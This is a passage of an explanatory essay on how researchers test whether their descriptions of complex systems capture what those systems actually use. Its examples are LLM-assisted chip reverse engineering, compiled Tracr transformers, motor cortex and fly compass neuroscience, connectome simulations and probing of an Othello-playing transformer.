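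Successors work at larger scales or recover more of the design. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) uses a neural network to find the registers that hold the current state of a chip's controllers, in netlists of millions of gates. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) recovers what the logic between the registers does. The method divides a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related flip-flops. A language model rewrites each piece as short, readable code, such as "counter + 1" in place of a chain of gates. A separate program then either proves that the code does exactly what the gates do or gives the model a case where the two differ.

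Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if the proof succeeded and the code had removed more than 60% of the gate-level operations. They required the reduction because a plain copy of the gates would also pass the proof. Their method succeeded at least once in 17 of 21 combinations of a model and a design, while giving the model the whole netlist succeeded in six. An earlier version of the method recovered part of an Intel 80386 processor, with 20,794 gates, in one of two attempts.

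They tested five ways of dividing the netlist, and only the one based on related flip-flops worked, even though the others also produced smaller pieces. A register's flip-flops change together and feed the same later logic, so this division follows distinctions that the rest of the chip responds to. Jonas and Kording's regional averages, by contrast, grouped transistors by location. The method requires knowledge of what each type of gate does, and it handles only designs with a single clock. When Efe and colleagues disguised the gates' functions, it could no longer recover the original design.

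A proof of identical behaviour is also weak evidence of understanding, because a language model can achieve identical behaviour by copying the netlist. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets language models tasks that they can't complete by copying, such as repairing a faulty circuit or writing software to control an undocumented one.

Even these tasks don't always require an investigator to look inside the system. In one, a model received a specification and a circuit with eight planted faults, and had to write tests that exposed them. With the original instructions, it spent 33% of its actions analysing the netlist and passed six times out of nine. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions to describe the circuit as a black box, the model spent 2% of its actions on the netlist, mostly compared the circuit's behaviour with the specification, and passed three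 times out of five. The samples are small, but they show that a model can pass this task either by analysing the netlist or by mostly comparing behaviour with the specification.

### Networks compiled from known programs

Researchers who study neural networks, like neuroscientists, have trouble checking their methods, because nobody knows what procedure a trained network follows. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides networks whose procedure is known. A person writes a short program, and the Tracr compiler calculates weights that make a transformer carry it out, without any training. A researcher can then run an interpretability method on the network and compare the method's findings with the program.

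One program that Tracr turns into a transformer sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. Given 3, 1, 2, it counts 2, 0 and 1 smaller numbers, so 3 goes last, 1 first and 2 in the middle. Tracr gives each variable in a program its own set of activations. To count and move the numbers, it uses the transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

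Trained networks are much less tidy than compiled ones, and often store more variables than they have separate activations for. To imitate this, Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer activations. One network ran a program that reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network used 14 activations at each position, but six were enough to do the task equally well. A version with eight had dropped the activations that told "a", "b" and "c" apart. The compiled network had recorded these differences but never used them, because the answer depends only on whether each letter is "x".

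After compression, the sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer matched those of the original. The original has a separate activation for each place in the list and marks a number's place by turning on the matching one. The compressed network seemed to use the size of a single activation instead. Both encodings distinguish the same places, but a researcher who relied on the compiler's labels would mark a correct description of the compressed network as wrong. Lindner and colleagues therefore see the change as a setback for using compressed networks as test cases, but also as a way to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

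Writing suitable programs is slow. For *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of test networks, a language model wrote 49 programs correctly and people had to write the rest. Most of the programs in the collection use only 3 to 10 basic operations. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the networks more realistic by training them. The training rewards a network when altering one of its components has the same effect as altering the matching component in a compiled network. This produced 85 networks with known procedures and less artificial weights, plus one based on a procedure that researchers believe they have found in GPT-2, an early language model.

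Lindner and colleagues report that another group had already used Tracr to evaluate a method for automatically finding the parts of a network responsible for a task. They treat such tests as a "minimum bar". A method that can't recover a ten-step program from a network that follows it exactly is unlikely to do better on a language model. But passing is weaker evidence, because the test networks contain only procedures that someone was able to write down, and a trained network may use others.

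## Motor cortex and the fly's compass

Neuroscientists have nothing like Tracr's programs to check their findings against, so they have to decide which differences in a brain's activity matter. Some of them think their field often gets this wrong.

### Codes that only the experimenter reads

When an animal sees a slanted bar, some cells in its visual cortex fire faster than they do for bars at other angles. Neuroscientists often say that the firing rate encodes the angle. But the oxygen level in nearby blood varies with the angle in a similar way, so by the same reasoning it encodes the angle too. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Romain Brette (2015) used this example to argue that a quantity can vary reliably with what an animal sees and still play no part in seeing. The microprocessor's transistors that were tuned to pixel brightness are a similar case.

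Brette's immediate subject was a dispute about spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send each other. Some theorists think firing rates, which are averages over many spikes, are enough to describe how the brain works. Others think the exact timing of spikes in different cells is essential. Researchers had tried to settle this by measuring how much an observer could learn about a stimulus from rates and from timing. Brette pointed out that rates should vary with the stimulus under both theories. Even if the brain computes entirely through spike timing, cells that are more involved in the computation will probably fire more, and their rates will then reflect how involved they are rather than what they signal.

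Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, extended the complaint to neural codes in general. He argues that a code depends on details the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for both a faint vertical bar and a bright tilted one. An experimenter who uses only bright bars can read the angle from the rate, but the animal sees both faint and bright bars, so the rate alone doesn't tell it the angle. He also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what it stands for, while an animal has to build up that knowledge from how its signals relate to each other and to its own actions. Finally, coding suggests a chain from stimulus to code to reader to response, but in a real brain, cells affect each other continuously and the animal's behaviour changes what its senses receive.

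The paper drew 27 commentaries. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) objected to the last argument and to a related claim that only the whole animal can have a function, not a part of its brain. They pointed out that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even though the whole animal benefits. They added that each link in a loop can still be a simple one-way relation, and that engineers routinely approximate continuous loops by repeating one-way steps. This seems right, since the 6502 works in a cycle and engineers explain it by giving each part a job.

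Other commentators conceded that experimenters too often report what they can decode from a brain, and suggested asking what the brain could decode. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) replied that a brain doesn't literally decode anything, since it never turns its spikes back into angles or speeds. He also rejected defining a code as any rule that links events in the world to cell activity. Some cells in the heart fire faster when an animal runs, and by that definition they would encode its running speed.

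Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, defend the search for neural codes while accepting a standard much like Brette's. They look for the "signals of the system", the differences in neural activity that make a difference to the animal's internal states and behaviour, and they hold that only a causal test can establish one. For example, black-and-white patterns that flicker in certain rhythms make people see colours. Electrical stimulation in the same rhythms makes people see spots of the same colours, which is good evidence that the rhythm itself produces the experience. This explanation doesn't require the brain to translate the rhythm back into a description of the light. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often researchers run such tests and whether "code" is a good word for what passes them.

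### Words from before neuroscience

Even with a good causal test, a researcher has to choose what to test for. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), György Buzsáki argues that neuroscientists take words such as attention, emotion and will from philosophy and psychology and then look for the part of the brain responsible for each. In his imaginary example, researchers scan people who are behaving greedily and find that some brain areas become more active. Colleagues can then object that the task measured selfishness or meanness. Better scans can't settle the matter, because nobody has agreed what counts as greed.

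Buzsáki's real example is theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. His teacher Endre Grastyán, who worked with cats, linked theta to the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Case Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, linked it to voluntary movement. As a student, Buzsáki tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were still, but critics answered that the animals were planning to move. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers had connected theta with almost every psychological term without agreeing on any.

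He proposed starting from the brain's own patterns. Researchers would record many cells together and try to predict when one of them fires, using either the animal's behaviour or the activity of the other cells. If the cells only track the animal's position, its position should predict the spikes about as well as the other cells do. If the other cells predict them much better, then "position" leaves something out, and the difference in accuracy shows roughly how much. This is a useful way to check whether a label is complete, but it doesn't provide a better label. Cells that share an input can also predict each other's activity without affecting each other.

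Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, agree that much of this research is bad but doubt that anyone can start from the brain alone. Barn owls, for example, can locate sounds in the dark. In one part of a bird's brainstem, cells receive signals through nerve fibres whose lengths vary systematically. A longer fibre delays a signal, which can make up for a sound reaching one ear slightly before the other. Someone who didn't know about this difference in arrival time would hardly have thought the lengths worth measuring.

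Poeppel and Adolfi also find psychological terms throughout Buzsáki's descriptions of brain patterns. For instance, he interprets one burst of hippocampal activity as a search through the past to predict the future. His account of theta supports their point, because his best summary is that theta accompanies preparatory behaviour but not eating, grooming or deep sleep, a division he takes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington's work of 1906. They would keep psychology's more carefully tested concepts, such as the syllable, and give behavioural and neural evidence equal weight.

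The two sides are closer than this suggests. APS's *The Brain from Inside Out* describes a 2020 lecture in which Buzsáki argued that what matters to the brain is how other cells classify the signals they receive from a hippocampal cell, not whether researchers call it a "place cell" or a "time cell". That is close to the definition of a system's own distinctions, and it lets researchers get their first ideas from anywhere.

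### Reaching in a preferred direction

The motor cortex is a part of the brain that helps to control voluntary movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos's group recorded single cells there while monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. Most of the cells followed a simple rule:

rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is a baseline rate, and k measures how strongly the cell's firing depends on direction. For one cell, b was 17.4 spikes a second and k was 17.3. Under the rule, that cell fires about 35 times a second for movements in its preferred direction, 17 times for movements at right angles, and hardly at all for movements in the opposite direction. The rule fitted 224 of 282 cells.

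One such cell's firing rate isn't enough to determine the direction of a movement. If this cell fires 26 times a second, the movement is at about 60 degrees to its preferred direction, but could be on any side of it. The group therefore represented each cell as an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate minus its baseline rate, and added the arrows together. If a cell fires below its baseline, its arrow points in the opposite direction.

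Suppose four cells prefer right, left, up and down, each with k = 1, and the movement is 30 degrees above rightward. The right cell's vote is 0.87 and the up cell's is 0.5. The left and down cells' votes are −0.87 and −0.5, which add another 0.87 to the right and 0.5 upward. The total is 1.73 to the right and 1 upward, which points 30 degrees above rightward.

Calculated from all 224 cells, this total, called the population vector, pointed close to the actual direction of the reach. In related experiments on a flat surface, the vector pointed the right way before the arm began to move, and even while a monkey waited for a signal to go. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) described how 475 cells could determine the direction uniquely. But the experimenters added up the cells' contributions themselves, and had not shown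 that any other part of the nervous system combines them in this way.

Engineers have used relations of this kind to control artificial limbs from brain recordings, as Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev point out in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024). That is valuable but, like a successful probe, it doesn't show what the brain does with the information.

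Cells can also follow the cosine rule without having anything to do with direction as such. Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi showed in 1988 that cells concerned with muscles could do so. For small movements, the speed at which a muscle shortens is roughly a weighted sum of the hand's speeds along the three axes of space:

muscle speed = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + g₃v₃ = |g| |v| cos θ

Here v is the hand's velocity, g contains the weights, and θ is the angle between the movement and the direction that shortens the muscle fastest. A cell that followed only this muscle would therefore seem to have a preferred reaching direction. In ordinary reaches, direction, speed, position and muscle activity all change together, and researchers found cells whose activity correlated with each.

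Eberhard Fetz, who studied the connections between cortical cells and muscles, challenged the whole approach in 1992. In *Saving the baby*, a reply to his critics, he suggested a stricter test. If a cell really codes direction, its activity should follow direction whatever force the movement requires and wherever the arm starts. Few cells in motor cortex seemed to pass, and fewer stayed consistent as researchers tried more situations.

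Some of the cells that Fetz had linked to particular muscles fired in ways that seemed wrong for those muscles. Other researchers called these "rogue cells" and assumed they were a minority. Fetz thought their activity might make sense when considered together. For example, one cell might send a muscle the right signal plus an extra wave, while another sends the right signal minus the same wave. The waves would cancel and the muscle would receive the right signal, although neither cell's activity looks like the movement.

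Fetz recommended training artificial networks to do the same tasks as the animals, because researchers can trace an artificial unit's connections and find out what it contributes. Kalaska and Crammond objected that a modeller could pick out the few units that happen to resemble real cells, just as experimenters had picked out cells that happened to match direction. Fetz agreed that this was a danger and said modellers should check whether the matching units are typical. He also admitted that some of his own evidence counted against his view, because certain cells connected to muscles followed steady force more closely than the individual muscle units they helped to drive.

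### Rotating patterns

In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and their colleagues proposed that researchers should stop asking what each cell stands for and ask how the whole population changes from moment to moment. Verduzco-Flores and De Schutter (2022) summarise the idea in *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* with two equations:

m = G(r)

τ dr/dt = h(r) + u

The list r contains the firing rates of the cells, and u is the input from other areas. The function h describes how the present rates lead to the next ones, and τ sets the speed of the change. The function G turns the rates into muscle activity, m. If u is small during the movement, preparing to reach means putting the cells into the right starting state. The connections between the cells then produce the activity that follows, without any cell needing to represent direction or force.

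Churchland's group looked for a particular kind of h, one that makes the state rotate. In two dimensions, with x and y as the strengths of two patterns of activity, it looks like this:

dx/dt = −ωy

dy/dt = ωx

If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then x follows cos ωt and y follows sin ωt, and the point (x, y) moves round a circle. The group reduced recordings of many different reaches to a few main patterns and searched for the planes in which these equations fitted best. In the best plane, the population's activity rotated in the same direction for nearly every reach, at about five turns a second, even though reaching is not a rhythmic movement. This plane captured roughly a quarter of the variation in the recordings. The starting point of the rotation depended on the state the monkey's cells had reached while it was preparing to move.

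In the equations, y peaks a quarter of a turn after x, which is 50 milliseconds at five turns a second. But any two groups of cells that peak one after the other, in the same order for every reach, will trace out part of a loop. Lebedev and colleagues (2019) produced rotations from simulated cells whose activity was arbitrary except that they peaked in a fixed order. Such an order could arise in many ways. Kuzmina and colleagues attribute it to waves of activity that spread across the cortex.

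Gamaleldin Elsayed and Cunningham had already tested a version of this objection in 2017. They generated artificial data that matched the recordings in how activity varied across cells, time and reaches, but was otherwise random. The rotation equations fitted the real recordings better than the artificial data. So smooth, tuned activity isn't enough to explain the rotations. A consistent sequence might be enough, but the test doesn't show what causes the sequence.

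The rotations could come from outside the motor cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained artificial networks to control a model arm using signals from the arm. The networks showed rotations even without connections among their units. The group also recorded from monkeys while an unexpected load pushed the arm about three centimetres off course. Rotations appeared in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the body. A loop from the brain to the arm and back through the senses can therefore produce them.

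To find out what drives the activity, researchers have to disturb it. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) did this in mice reaching for food. Shutting down the thalamus, a major source of input to the cortex, disrupted both the cortical activity and the reach at any point in the movement. So, at least for mice making this movement, the input u in the equations above is not small, and the motor cortex doesn't run through a pattern by itself once it has started.

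Two experiments on monkeys further support Churchland's view. Daniel O'Shea and colleagues (2022) stimulated the motor cortex with light or electric current during reaches. The resulting changes in activity altered the movement when they fell within the few patterns that the population normally uses for reaching, but even large changes outside those patterns had little effect. Emily Oby and colleagues (2025) let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex, and found that the monkeys couldn't run through the usual sequence of activity backwards, even when rewarded for it. So the sequence reflects constraints in the circuit and its inputs, and is not just an artifact of the analysis.

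O'Shea's result is especially relevant to finding a system's own distinctions because it separates differences that the rest of the motor system responds to from differences that it mostly doesn't respond to. A researcher can locate these differences only as directions in a space with one dimension for each cell, and they don't correspond to "left", "fast" or any other familiar word.

### A compass in a ring

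Heading, the direction an animal faces, is an ordinary human concept, and in the fruit fly it corresponds closely to a pattern of brain activity. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen. When the fly turned the ball, a bright bar on the screen moved as if the fly itself had turned. The researchers watched cells that form a ring in the centre of the brain and had been modified to glow when active.

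At any moment, one stretch of the ring was bright. As the fly turned, this bump of activity moved round the ring through about the same angle. The bump also followed the fly's turns in darkness, although errors built up, and could stay in place for more than thirty seconds when the fly stood still, so it was not just a response to the bar.

The bump's position did not mean the same thing in every fly. When the bar was straight ahead, the bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the lower left in another. If researchers measure both angles in the appropriate direction,

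bump position = heading + offset

and the offset varies from fly to fly. A probe trained to read one fly's heading would give wrong answers for the next fly until someone measured the new offset. After that, the same rule would work again, because a quarter turn of the fly still moves the bump a quarter of the way round.

Twenty years earlier, theorists had described a circuit that would behave like this. In the 1980s, James Ranck had found cells in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular way. William Skaggs and colleagues proposed in 1995 that such cells might be connected as if they formed a ring. In their model, each cell excites its neighbours, which sustains a bump of activity, and cells across the ring inhibit each other, which prevents a second bump. Two more sets of cells move the bump. One passes activity a step clockwise and the other a step anticlockwise, and each is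 more active when the animal turns in the matching direction.

The fly's compass cells lie in a physical ring, whereas the ring in the rat model only described the connections, and neighbouring cells in the model could be anywhere in the tissue. The fly's shifting cells receive a copy of the bump in another part of the brain, the protocerebral bridge, and send their output back to the ring about an eighth of a turn to one side. While the fly stands still, the cells that shift the bump clockwise and those that shift it anticlockwise balance each other. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active and excites the cells just ahead of the bump, while inhibition suppresses the cells behind it.

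### Moving the bump

Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) tested whether the ring sustains its own bump. They aimed a laser at part of the ring in flies whose cells responded to light, which created a second bump. The original bump disappeared. The new one stayed after the laser was turned off and moved naturally from its new position. If the ring only relayed signals from elsewhere, the bump should have returned to its old position. Jonathan Green and colleagues (2017) stimulated the shifting cells at one place and moved the bump in the direction expected from the wiring.

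Neither experiment shows that the fly uses the bump. In 2019 Green and colleagues took flies that were walking steadily in one direction and briefly moved the bump by activating some of the ring's cells with a chemical. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been. A fly's surroundings and actual heading had not changed, but it behaved as if it had gone off course. This kind of evidence was missing for the population vector in the 1980s.

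The fly also needs somewhere to store the direction it wants to go. Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues (2024) found cells whose activity marks this goal, and could make a fly walk in a direction of their choosing by stimulating them. Another group of cells compares the goal with the heading. They receive the heading with a shift to one side in the left half of the brain and to the other side in the right half. In a simplified model, with h as the heading, g as the goal and s as the shift, the difference between the two halves is

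cos(h − g − s) − cos(h − g + s) = 2 sin(s) sin(h − g)

This is zero when the fly faces its goal, and its sign depends on which side of the goal the fly is facing, so the fly can use it to steer.

The offset doesn't matter because the fly compares its heading with its goal, and both are positions in the fly's own coordinates. For heading h, goal g and offset c, (h + c) − (g + c) is still h − g. No position on the ring has to mean north, so two flies can walk in the same direction with their bumps in different places.

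The offset can also change. Cells that respond to things in particular parts of the fly's view inhibit the cells of the ring. Studies by Yvette Fisher and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, both in 2019, indicate that this inhibition weakens between cells that are repeatedly active together. If the bump is usually at the top of the ring when the bar is ahead, the cells that respond to the bar there come to inhibit that position less, and the bump later tends to move there when the bar is ahead. After some minutes in an altered virtual world, a fly could have a new offset.

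"Heading" is therefore a good description of what the bump tracks, but it omits how the fly works out its heading, what can fool it, and why the same bump position means different things in different flies. Researchers found these things by studying the brain. But they knew to look for a heading signal, and had a model to compare it with, because of the human concept of heading and earlier work on rats. This fits Poeppel and Adolfi's account of how discoveries happen better than it fits a method that begins with brain patterns alone. It also fits Byrnes's experience that facts about the brain become useful once you have a theory.

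### What the wiring added

The fly's brain is so small that researchers can photograph thin slices of it with an electron microscope and trace every cell and its connections. In 2020, a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of about 25,000 cells in the central part of the brain. Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues (2020) and Brad Hulse, Hannah Haberkern and colleagues (2021) used data of this kind to study the compass.

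Hulse and colleagues found the main parts that the theory required. The ring's cells excite the shifting cells, which send signals back to the ring with the expected displacement, and another type of cell provides inhibition between distant positions. They also found direct connections between the ring's cells and many extra loops between cell types, which the theory had not predicted. The map showed where the heading signal goes next, including the cells that compare it with a goal. Before the 2024 experiments recorded the goal and tested the comparison, Hulse and colleagues could already propose how these cells steer the fly.

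The wiring map was useful because recordings had already shown what the bump does, so researchers could look for connections that would hold it in place and move it. Someone who had only the wiring would see a ring-shaped structure with a regular, shifted pattern of connections, and might well guess that it handles a circular quantity. But that could be a heading, the position of the sun or the time of day.

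### From wiring maps to simulations

The first complete connectome was that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published it in 1986 after more than a decade of work. In a 2012 debate that Poeppel and Adolfi quote, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said the connectome "by itself has not explained anything", though he granted that it had been a foundation for many elegant experiments.

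Researchers could do these experiments because the map showed them where to intervene. Martin Chalfie and colleagues (1985) used wiring data from the same project to pick out the cells that might carry signals from the worm's touch receptors to its muscles. They killed candidate cells with a laser and watched which worms stopped backing away from a touch on the head or moving forward from a touch on the tail. They explained this simple behaviour well, but only by combining the map, the interventions and the worms' responses.

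Even a complete wiring map leaves out much of how cells affect each other. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated cells in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. One reason is that nerve cells also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't wired to. Electron microscope images don't show which cells these chemicals affect, and they often don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

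In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and around 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a simulation. They gave every cell the same simple rule for when to fire, made each connection's strength proportional to its number of contact points, and used predictions of which chemical each cell releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits other cells. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts. The simulation also correctly predicted several cells that flies need for feeding and made useful predictions about how flies clean their antennae.

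The fact that such a crude model works at all suggests that the wiring does much to determine how these short paths from sense to muscle behave. But the model's cells are silent until something activates them, and it leaves out chemicals that diffuse between cells, learning, and changes in mood or hunger. The researchers also chose behaviours whose inputs and outputs they already knew. Even a perfect simulation of a brain would still need explaining, as the 6502 simulator does.

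Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built networks with the connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained them to detect motion in films. Training set the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections. The networks' predictions of how real cells respond agreed well with 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to light, which respond to dark, and which prefer a certain direction of movement. The training used no recordings from flies, but it did rely on knowing what problem this part of the brain solves. Marr recommended starting with that knowledge, which is missing for much of the brain.

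Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how well wiring predicts a network's activity without such knowledge. They made an artificial "teacher" network, gave a "student" network exactly the same connections, and let it learn the other properties of the cells. Students could reproduce the teacher's output on a task even when their internal activity was quite different. Training the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's cells was often enough to make the activity of the remaining cells match too. If this holds for real brains, researchers may not need to record every cell in a brain they have mapped, but they will still need to record some.

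MICrONS, which published its main results in 2025, is the largest project so far to combine the two kinds of data. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 cells in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched films, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the data to show that cells with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would explain. They trained an artificial network to predict each cell's activity from the film, then compared the cells' responses using the numbers the network had learned. Those numbers predict the cells' activity well, but, as with the activity itself, nobody has yet worked out what most of them stand for.

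## Networks that play Othello and chess

When a network predicts moves in a board game, researchers have good reason to expect its activations to contain the position of the pieces. They can also calculate that position for every game and compare it with what they find in the activations. Much of this work uses Othello.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

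### From black and white to mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that a player can fill. The training data included neither the rules nor any sign that the symbols referred to a board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

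Memorising games can't explain the network's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

This behaviour suggests that the network keeps track of the board, but it doesn't show how. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up activations using fixed weights, misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, only slightly better than the 27% it misclassified on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small network, misclassified just 1.7% of squares in the best layer. A probe this flexible might have computed the board state itself, but it still misclassified about 25% of squares on an untrained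 network, so the information evidently came from training.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network linearly represented whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the best layer, linear probes trained on this distinction misclassified about 0.4% of squares, while linear probes for black and white misclassified about 25%.

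A two-turn example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one disc stays black and another stays white for both turns. The black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Let s be a number in the network that is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Disc | Whose turn | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black's | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White's | −1 | −1 |
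| White | Black's | −1 | 1 |
| White | White's | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" calculates as + bt + c, with fixed a, b and c, and reports black if the result is positive. For the black disc, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Their sum is 2c, so c must be positive. For the white disc, −a + b + c and a − b + c must both be negative. Their sum is also 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both requirements. A nonlinear probe can multiply s by t, which gives 1 for the black disc and −1 for the white one on either turn.

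A linear probe for colour can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. On average over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that does this perfectly but guesses the colour of every disc will be wrong about a quarter of the time. This is close to the error rate both groups measured.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than "black" and "white". With these labels, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network can use the same weights on every turn. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Black and white had seemed the obvious labels because people see those colours on the board.

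### Changing the board inside the network

Both groups used interventions to check whether the network relied on this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. On this measure, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. Li and colleagues had to change several layers in succession, because later layers still received information about the original board.

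Nanda and colleagues did the same thing more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

These interventions show that the network uses the board, but not which labels are right. On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", so the intervention succeeds under either description. The main argument for "mine" and "yours" is simplicity, since one fixed direction works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues accept that such judgements may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation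 of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

They also found that the board only partly explains the network's moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, it may be able to use simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded. Yet changing its internal board still changed the moves in the second half of the game, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

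### What probes can miss

A probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use, such as the differences between letters in the compiled network that counted "x". The risk of being misled this way is greater in large networks. If a network calculates enough different numbers from an input, a linear probe can read almost any simple property of the input from them, whether or not training had anything to do with that property.

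Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a control experiment in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They took random points in a square, converted each point's two coordinates into 256 values of wave-like functions, and fed these to a small network. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from a trained network, and also from an untrained network with random weights once it had about 100 units.

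The reverse test was to predict the activations from the coordinates. In networks with 1,024 units, R², the share of the variation in the activations that the coordinates accounted for, was about 0.2 without training, 0.99 after training with a penalty that discourages large weights, and 0.78 after training without the penalty. The ordinary probe, however, did equally well on both trained networks.

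This reverse test helps identify probes that succeed too easily, but it doesn't show what a network uses, because a network might depend heavily on a quantity that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a network can represent something faithfully along a curve and still score low, because the test detects only straight-line relations.

### Rules for particular squares

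Later researchers asked how the Othello network computes the state of the board and uses it to find legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe individual units with decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square is empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees predicted the activations of 913 out of 2,048 units well, with an R² above 0.7.

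Many of these units respond to a pattern that makes one move legal. For example, a move is legal if its square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". A unit may respond to this pattern for only one square and one diagonal.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square: one that makes a move there legal and a different one as a control. They then set to zero all the units whose rules matched the first pattern. The table shows how often this sharply reduced the network's probability for the move. It covers the 48 squares where the effects were clearest, which are those outside the central block of sixteen.

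| Fall in the move's probability | Move legal through the chosen pattern | Move legal through the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| To below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| To below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The units therefore contribute to the moves their rules describe. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it. In another test, Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like units with the outputs of their decision trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the units altogether, its accuracy fell sharply.

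Local rules also help to produce the network's representation of the board. Singh and colleagues describe a unit, discovered in 2024, that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule can only be a rough guide, because it doesn't depend on the colours of the discs.

The network has an accurate model of the board and uses it. But it seems to have many separate rules for trapping discs from particular squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it in every direction from every square. Someone who found the board model with a probe might wrongly assume that the network also had a general rule for trapping.

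However, the collection of rules is incomplete. The decision trees described fewer than half the units in the sixth layer well, though some of the others may follow rules that take more than four questions to express. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar (2025), who found circuits that local rules don't cover, which carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one turn to the next.

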